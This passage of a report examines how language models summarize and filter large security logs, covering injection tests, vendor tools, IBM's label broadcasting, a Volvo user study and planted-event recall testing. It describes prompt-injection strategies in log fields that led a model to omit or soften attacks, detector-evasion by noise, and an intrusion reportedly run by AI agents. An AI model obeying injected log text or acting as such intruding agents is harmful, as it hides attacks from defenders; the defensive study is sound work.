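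Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each task, of which 120 recorded attacks. They added text to one field of each attack entry, using four strategies: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitation of the software's own markers and verdicts, and instructions disguised as encoded text. The model then labeled the entry, summarized it or recommended a response. For summaries, the attacker succeeded if the model followed the added instruction, omitted or softened the attack, or ended with a harmless verdict that the entry contradicted.

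The table gives the attacker's success rates averaged over the four strategies, except in the last column, which covers only summaries of entries that imitated the software's markers.

| Defense | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All tasks | Summaries, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% | 75% |
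| Marking and removal of suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% | 27% |
| Marking and a fixed output format | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% | 38% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable output under every defense. Pandey and Bhujang explain that a summary lets the model decide more, including which evidence matters, what to omit and how to express uncertainty. In the condition where the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, they counted no explicit "benign" labels. They conclude that the model usually omitted the attack, softened it or suggested that no action was needed, so a monitor that looks only for "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these failures. The exact split between explicit labels and other failures is uncertain, because the sample summary they print for this strategy does call the entry benign.

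The added text probably caused most of these failures. Instructions disguised as encoded text never succeeded in the summary task, which suggests that the model usually mentioned the attack when the added text had no effect. No separate test used the same entries without added text.

An attacker who picks the most effective strategy could do better than the averages suggest, because the averages include two strategies that rarely or never worked. Imitation succeeded in 38 percent of summaries under the defense with the lowest average and in 27 percent when suspicious phrases were removed, though with 120 entries per condition the difference could be due to chance. For labels, false claims of authority succeeded 68 percent of the time without a defense, 15 percent when the fields were marked, and 33 percent when the output format was also fixed. Restricting the format cannot remove an influence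 that has already changed how the model reads the entry.

The experiment covers one small model from 2024, and such results can become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would suppress 92 percent of attack labels without a defense, but they suppressed none in the test of the real model. The log entries were synthetic, and production systems may shorten or reformat the fields that contain the injected text.

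More importantly for large logs, the model analyzed one entry at a time, so the experiment does not show how one injected line would affect the analysis of a 1,000-line chunk. The other lines might weaken its influence, or the injected line might change the note on the whole chunk and hide several attacks at once. A pre-filter could also discard the line, and a parser might mask the injected text along with the rest of a variable value, in which case the masking that hides evidence could protect the model. But a filter that favors unusual entries might be especially likely to select the injected line because its text is strange.

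Current defenses against prompt injection look for instructions, so they generally cannot detect a false claim that contains none, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026). Such claims don't always work. In a study the paper cites, planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Noise and mimicry are even harder to recognize from their text, because the lines may contain neither an instruction nor a false statement.

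Breitinger and colleagues argue that an attack can succeed without fully convincing the human examiner. People tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, so a plausible summary that leaves out the intrusion may be enough. In their tests, they therefore count an error as a successful attack unless the model gives a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error.

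### What the attempt costs the intruder

Noise can draw attention to an intruder who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A flood that overloads an audit program may slow the server or trigger an alert about traffic. Smaller additions are harder to notice. In the browser recordings used by Goyal and colleagues, the added activity made the attack recording about as large as a normal one, so a simple count of events would not have exposed it. In the DARPA recording, evading ProvDetector required additions equal to 0.2 percent of all activity.

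The added actions also leave their own evidence. They start from processes the intruder controls, so an investigator with the complete provenance graph can trace them back to the point of entry. Goyal and colleagues ran a live test in which the attacker could not read the victim's logs and had to guess which websites the victim normally visited. The attack still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn. ProvDetector raised no alarm and selected none of the malicious activity, but it ranked some of the attacker's harmless website visits among the most unusual paths. An analyst investigating those visits could have found the intrusion.

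In most of their other experiments, Goyal's group gave the attacker access to the victim's logs, which a real intruder may lack. Attacks prepared for one setting of a detector nearly always worked when the researchers changed the setting, and the lowest success rate was 86 percent. Changing the type of detector mattered more. Additions designed for StreamSpot did not fool Unicorn or ProvDetector, and those designed for ProvDetector did not fool the other two. The researchers eventually evaded all three with a combination of methods, but only when they applied the methods in the right order. Selecting events in several different ways should therefore make evasion harder, though it does not guarantee detection.

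An intruder seldom sees the model's summary, and so cannot easily tell whether it left out the evidence. This uncertainty protects defenders less when the product is widely sold because, as Breitinger and colleagues explain, the vendor ships the same prompts and workflows to every customer. An intruder can obtain a copy and practice on it, although a later version may behave differently.

Randomly sampling the discarded lines would add uncertainty that an intruder could not remove by practice. A 1 percent sample would have only a 1 in 100 chance of containing the single 03:20 scheduled task. But if an intruder added 10,000 lines of noise and the filter discarded them, about 100 would appear in the sample, where an analyst or a model could check what had produced them.

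## What deployed systems, incidents and audits show

### Limits in product documentation

Elastic and Microsoft both sell security software that uses a language model to summarize alerts. If an event triggers no alert, the model normally never receives it, no matter how many alerts it can read. For example, rules that look only for failed logins would not flag the 03:12 login.

Elastic's Attack Discovery looks for alerts that belong to the same attack. It analyzes up to 100 alerts from the last 24 hours by default, according to Elastic's documentation page *Run from the Attack Discovery page*. Users can change the number and the period, or write a query to select particular alerts. An older page, *Attack Discovery*, gives a maximum of 500 alerts. Selecting more alerts than the model can handle may cause an error, which is safer than silently dropping the excess because the user learns that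 something went wrong.

The 24-hour window can split an intrusion that lasts less than a day. If the company in the running example schedules a daily run at noon, one run covers the login, the scheduled task and the credential read, and the next covers the connection to the second host and the upload. This split can happen even if all five events trigger alerts.

The model also receives only some of the fields in each alert, by default those that follow the Elastic Common Schema, a standard set of field names. If the company's backup system stored the unfamiliar address under a custom field name, the model would receive the login alert without the address unless someone had added that field in the settings.

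In *Attack Discovery Questions and Feedback*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a customer called willemdh asked how version 8.14.3 chose among 250 to 400 alerts a day. Elastic replied that the software sent the model the 20 alerts with the highest risk scores, which is 5 to 8 percent of this customer's daily alerts. The customer once saw the tool choose ten identical alerts, which would take up half of the default list. Repeated alerts can therefore crowd out other evidence even when no intruder is trying to make that happen.

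In a newer version of Attack Discovery, a component called a skill selects alerts by relevance, unless the user turns it off and uses a query instead. Elastic's *Configure Attack Discovery settings from the Attacks view* gives no ranking rule for the skill, but it describes a validation step that removes any finding that cites an alert outside the analysis. This step catches invented evidence, but it cannot detect alerts that the model overlooked or never received. Users who select alerts with a query can preview the selection, but they have to compare it with the full list of alerts themselves to find out what the tool left out.

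According to Microsoft's documentation, an assistant called Copilot in Defender can summarize incidents, which are groups of alerts linked by the software, of up to 100 alerts. The summary may include when and where the attack started, a timeline and the machines involved, and the analyst can click through to the evidence. The documentation doesn't cover what happens to incidents with more than 100 alerts, or whether a summary indicates that it has omitted an alert. A customer would have to test whether the product drops alerts without notice. This matters because Copilot starts writing the summary as soon as an analyst opens the incident, so it may be the first thing the analyst reads.

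### A filter that trusts other tools

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses to detect insiders who misuse their access. These insiders act through valid accounts, like the intruder in the running example.

RedChronos filters logs twice before a model reads them. The first filter checks that the system supports the type of log and looks for text intended to attack the model. The second checks whether another of the company's security tools has already processed the record. If so, the record skips the models and goes to a scoring step, then to an audit database. This avoids duplicate work, but it makes the models depend on the other tools' results. If the security software on a machine had marked the 03:20 scheduled task as harmless, the models would not read that record, even though the odd login eight minutes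 earlier makes it suspicious.

Several models vote on each remaining record. Each model's weight is

100 × [αP + βD + γA + δ(1 − F)],

where P is its precision on test data, D its detection rate, A its accuracy and F its false positive rate. The four coefficients add up to 1, and the company can raise β if missed attacks matter most. Only models with a weight above 80 vote, and RedChronos treats a record as abnormal if the models that flag it hold more than half of the total weight. Each vote concerns one record, so voting does not restore a link between two records that look harmless separately.

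On two public test collections, RedChronos detected 98.7 and 99.3 percent of the malicious records. But all four of its scores on each collection are identical to those of a single model, DeepSeek-V3 on the first and a smaller model on the second, so the results show no benefit from having several models vote. Li and colleagues refined the prompts on 4,000 records from the first collection, which may have raised the scores there.

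The RedChronos paper reports that the system reduces the number of records staff have to review in Xiaohongshu's own logs by about 90 percent, but it gives no detection rate for those logs. The reduction doesn't show whether the system keeps the records that matter, because discarding 90 percent of records at random would save as much work. Xiaohongshu's security engineers check the system's automatic decisions for errors, and the results of those checks would be much better evidence about lost events.

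### One label for many lines

A tool that IBM uses for software support saves work by having a model read only one line of each kind. Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs*, call the method label broadcasting:

1. A parser groups the lines that share a template.
2. Software picks one line at random from each group.
3. Small language models label this line with a type of problem, such as an error or a delay, or with "information" if it reports no problem. They also extract details such as error codes and user IDs.
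4. Software copies the result to every line in the group.

Labeling the types of problem in 170,000 lines took about 11 seconds this way, compared with 3,031 seconds when the model read every line. For one financial company, the tool reduced 425,000 lines to 74 representative ones. It labeled 40 of these as information, which Gupta and colleagues say engineers can safely ignore at first, so 34 lines remained.

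Label broadcasting can hide a line that differs from the rest of its group only in its values. If 4,000 successful logins share a template, the chance that the software picks the 03:12 login to represent them is 1 in 4,000. Otherwise, that login receives whatever label the model gives the routine login chosen instead. One of the tool's reports lists representative lines from rarest to most common, so it would show a single ordinary login near the bottom. Another report shows only short periods that contain at least one problem, so it would include the 03:12 login only if something else went wrong at about the same time.

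The login is still in the labeled log, where an engineer who knows the unfamiliar address can search for it. Labeling every line separately might not have flagged the login, because these models detect software faults and a successful login is not a fault.

Gupta and colleagues compared labeling each log line separately with broadcasting one line's label to its whole group, using lines from three products. The labels differed on only 5 of 844 lines for two of the products, and on 62 of 662 for the third. Of those 62, separate labeling was right on 21, broadcasting on 28, and neither on 13. Broadcasting therefore did no worse on average, but the average is weak evidence about rare lines whose values matter. The extended version, *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025), prints two of the 21 lines that broadcasting got wrong. One records a successful web request that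 broadcasting labeled an error, presumably because a failed request represented the group. If the software had picked the successful request instead, the failed ones would have been labeled "information".

The models were also less reliable on unfamiliar products. Their recall, averaged across problem types, was 75 to 83 percent on products represented in their training data, but 47 percent on the financial product that produced the 425,000 lines. In some of these errors, the models only mistook one type of problem for another, which would not hide the line, but the 34 lines may still not include every kind of problem in the log.

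IBM's support engineers gave feedback on 565 of 2,394 support cases and found the tool useful in 47 percent of them. The survey covered usefulness, time saved and desired features, so it cannot show how often the tool missed something. Some users asked for line numbers or links to the source files so they could read the surrounding messages.

When an engineer in software support misses a relevant log line, the customer's problem remains unsolved, so the engineer has a reason to keep looking. In security, a missed intrusion may not lead to a complaint that would restart the search.

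### Engineers with and without summaries

Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) studied how summaries affect the people who use them. In *From Logs to Lessons*, they observed eight engineers at Volvo Cars looking for the causes of five real test failures. The logs ranged from 8 to 727 megabytes. For each failure, one engineer had the raw logs and summaries written by GPT-4o, and another had only the raw logs. Two of the engineers worked on two failures each, once with summaries and once without.

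A map step and a reduce step like those in the running example produced the summaries. In the map step, the model received each message's index, count, type and text. The format had no separate time field, so the same design would remove the hour of the 03:12 login from a security log unless the message text included it. An engineer could use the index to find the original message.

In the map step, the model was prompted for important errors. In the reduce step, it was prompted to build the final summary around points that the notes had in common and to include information unique to each note. A decisive event that appears in only one note would still get less weight than points that recur. These instructions suit failures that produce many related error messages, but are much less suited to an intrusion that uses a valid password.

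The engineers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Median rating | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |

With so few engineers, these differences could easily be due to chance. The interviews are more informative. Engineers complained that the summaries contained irrelevant details and described normal behavior as a problem. Those who filtered the logs and generated new summaries found the new ones more useful, which supports the view that a pre-filter helps when the person choosing it knows what to look for.

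Most of the engineers in Ekström and colleagues' study read the summary near the start and then worked from the raw logs. One argued that a bad summary does little harm because he would have to do the job anyway. This holds for a known test failure, which somebody must explain, but a security analyst who reads a summary of an apparently quiet day may never open the log. The researchers measured workload and collected opinions, but did not count the events that the summaries omitted.

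### The Hugging Face reconstruction

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used language models to detect and reconstruct an intrusion. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), citing the company's disclosure, reports that a model separated real signals from noise in security data, and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. Detection succeeded even though the data had been narrowed, and the narrowing may well have helped.

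The company then gave a log of the attacker's actions to a group of language-model agents. The agents built a timeline, identified the affected credentials, extracted signs that could help others recognize the attack, and separated out at least some of the attacker's decoy activity. The disclosure doesn't show whether the decoys had delayed detection.

The companion replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13 and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. At 100 tokens per action, the full list would take about 1.8 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context window. That is still only about a fiftieth of the day's log in the running example, and the listed actions had already been attributed to the attacker. Reconstructing a timeline from such a list is much easier than finding the attacker's actions among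 millions of ordinary events.

Hugging Face first tried analyzing the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked some requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026). No account links the refusals to lost evidence. In an automated map step, however, a refused chunk could produce an empty note, which a reduce step might treat as a sign that the chunk contained nothing suspicious. The software should record such chunks as unread and send them to another model.

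When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. It had found no evidence of access to customer data but was still investigating. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, the company later reported that the attacker had accessed customer content in five datasets, all of it solutions to security challenges. Because the earlier statement was provisional, the later finding does not show that the analysis had lost evidence.

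Neither Help Net Security's report nor the replay mentions any action that the agents missed, and neither measures how complete the reconstruction is. The figure of 17,613 counts only the actions in the reconstruction, not those missing from it. OpenAI has said that its own models carried out the intrusion during an internal test. If OpenAI kept a full record of their actions, it could be compared with Hugging Face's timeline to calculate what share of the actions the timeline contains, which is possible for few real intrusions.

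Elastic Security Labs also claims that Elastic's existing detection rules cover several stages of the attack, but it does not claim complete coverage. Elastic sells the product that contains these rules, and it matched them to public descriptions of the attack. The comparison is reasonable guidance on which rules to turn on, but weak evidence that they would have caught the intrusion in Hugging Face's own data.

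### Losses that leave no record

Reports from deployed systems undercount missed intrusions because nobody records an intrusion they didn't notice. Suppose ten intrusions occur in a year, the pre-filter removes all evidence of two, and the company detects the other eight. Its records will show eight intrusions and an apparent detection rate of 100 percent. The company will count the other two only if it learns of them another way, such as from a customer, the police or a ransom demand. In ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, the researchers could count missed attacks because they knew in advance which alerts came from attacks.

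A company can partly measure how many intrusions its language-model system misses by comparing the system's findings with those of analysts who search the raw logs by hand. Suppose the system finds eight intrusions and the analysts find five, four of which the system also found. Four out of five gives the system a detection rate of roughly 80 percent, and eight detections at that rate suggest about ten intrusions in total. Together the two methods found nine, so both missed about one.

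This estimate assumes that the two methods miss intrusions independently. If both use the same SIEM, both miss any event that never reached it, so the true number of intrusions is probably higher. With so few intrusions, the estimate is also very uncertain.

Reviewing confirmed intrusions has a similar bias. An investigator can list the decisive events from the original logs and find the step where each one disappeared. This is worth doing after every incident because it reveals specific faults in the filter or the prompts. But it covers only intrusions that left enough evidence for someone to find them, so it will tend to overestimate average recall.

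### Tracing planted events

Defenders can avoid this bias by causing the events themselves. For the running example, a test would work as follows:

1. A tester logs in to a real but harmless account from an address it has never used, creates a scheduled task, reads a file of fake credentials, connects to a second host and uploads a file of random data. The tester records the exact time and details of each action.
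2. The normal pipeline runs without any special treatment of these events.
3. The tester looks for each event in the SIEM, the pre-filter's output, the chunk notes and the final summary.
4. For each event still present, the tester also checks for the losses that stage recall does not count: a missing detail, a broken link or a harmless-sounding description.

Performing the actions on a real machine is a better test than inserting lines into the SIEM, because inserted lines cannot reveal a failure in log collection. Inserting lines takes less effort, though, and is good enough for repeated tests of the filter and the model.

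The table shows invented results for 20 such tests, with five events each.

| Point in the pipeline | Events present | Stage recall | Present with the telling detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions performed | 100 | – | 100 |
| SIEM | 96 | 96% | 96 |
| After the pre-filter | 72 | 75% | 72 |
| Chunk notes | 63 | 88% | 45 |
| Final summary | 54 | 86% | 30 |

These results would show the company that the pre-filter loses more events than the two model steps combined. Perfect model steps would add at most 18 events to the summary, while a perfect pre-filter would give the models 24 more to read. The last column shows that the model mentions many events without the address or account that made them suspicious, so the company should also change the format of the notes.

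The tester should also count how many of the 20 intrusions are missing entirely from the summary, since the events of one intrusion may be lost together. Even if all 20 appear in the summary, the true rate of complete misses could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Getting that limit below 5 percent takes 59 tests without a miss, and below 1 percent takes 299. These limits apply only to intrusions like the ones tested.

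Planted events can easily be too conspicuous. A scheduled task called "security_test" would probably attract the model's attention, because the models in AuditBench relied heavily on names. The tester should use ordinary names and vary the accounts, times and methods. Each test also needs a new address, because an address used in an earlier test is no longer new to the account. Afterwards, the company should remove the test events from any history that its detectors use to define normal behavior.

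Repeating the model steps on the same log shows whether omissions are random or systematic. If the final summary omits the scheduled task in three runs out of ten, summarizing twice and combining the results may recover it. If the summary omits the task every time, the prompt or the note format probably needs to change. The tester should also run the pipeline on the same log without the planted events. If the summary still warns about the same machine, the planted events may not have caused the earlier warning.

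### Sampling the discarded lines

Planted events test only the kinds of intrusion that someone thought to stage. Random sampling can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it will rarely find a particular event. In the running example, the pre-filter discards 900,000 lines a day. An analyst who checks 3,000 of them at random has a 0.33 percent chance of seeing a particular lost event. At ten seconds per line, the check would take more than eight hours.

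A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the discarded lines include K that the filter should have kept, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

(1 − 3,000/900,000)^K.

If the filter dropped about 900 relevant lines, a random sample of 3,000 of the 900,000 dropped lines would have a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. An analyst who finds nothing wrong in such a sample can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the filter dropped no more than about 900 relevant lines. The intrusion in the example has only five decisive events. If the filter dropped one of them, the analyst would have to check 855,000 of the 900,000 lines to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

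Sampling works much better for large mistakes. If a new rule wrongly excludes the backup account, removing 5,000 lines in a day, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 17 of them. The analyst still has to realize that they should have been kept, and any one of them may look harmless. A list of the accounts, machines and templates that lost the most lines since the previous day would make such a mistake easier to notice.

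Dividing the sample by template improves the chance of finding rare kinds of events. If 40 of the discarded lines record new scheduled tasks and the analyst checks three of them, the chance of finding the 03:20 task is 7.5 percent, more than 20 times higher than in a simple random sample. The same method makes the 03:12 login harder to find. If the filter discarded 4,000 successful logins and the analyst checks three of them, the chance of finding that login is less than 0.1 percent. The search for new addresses described earlier would find it directly if the company had kept the discarded lines.
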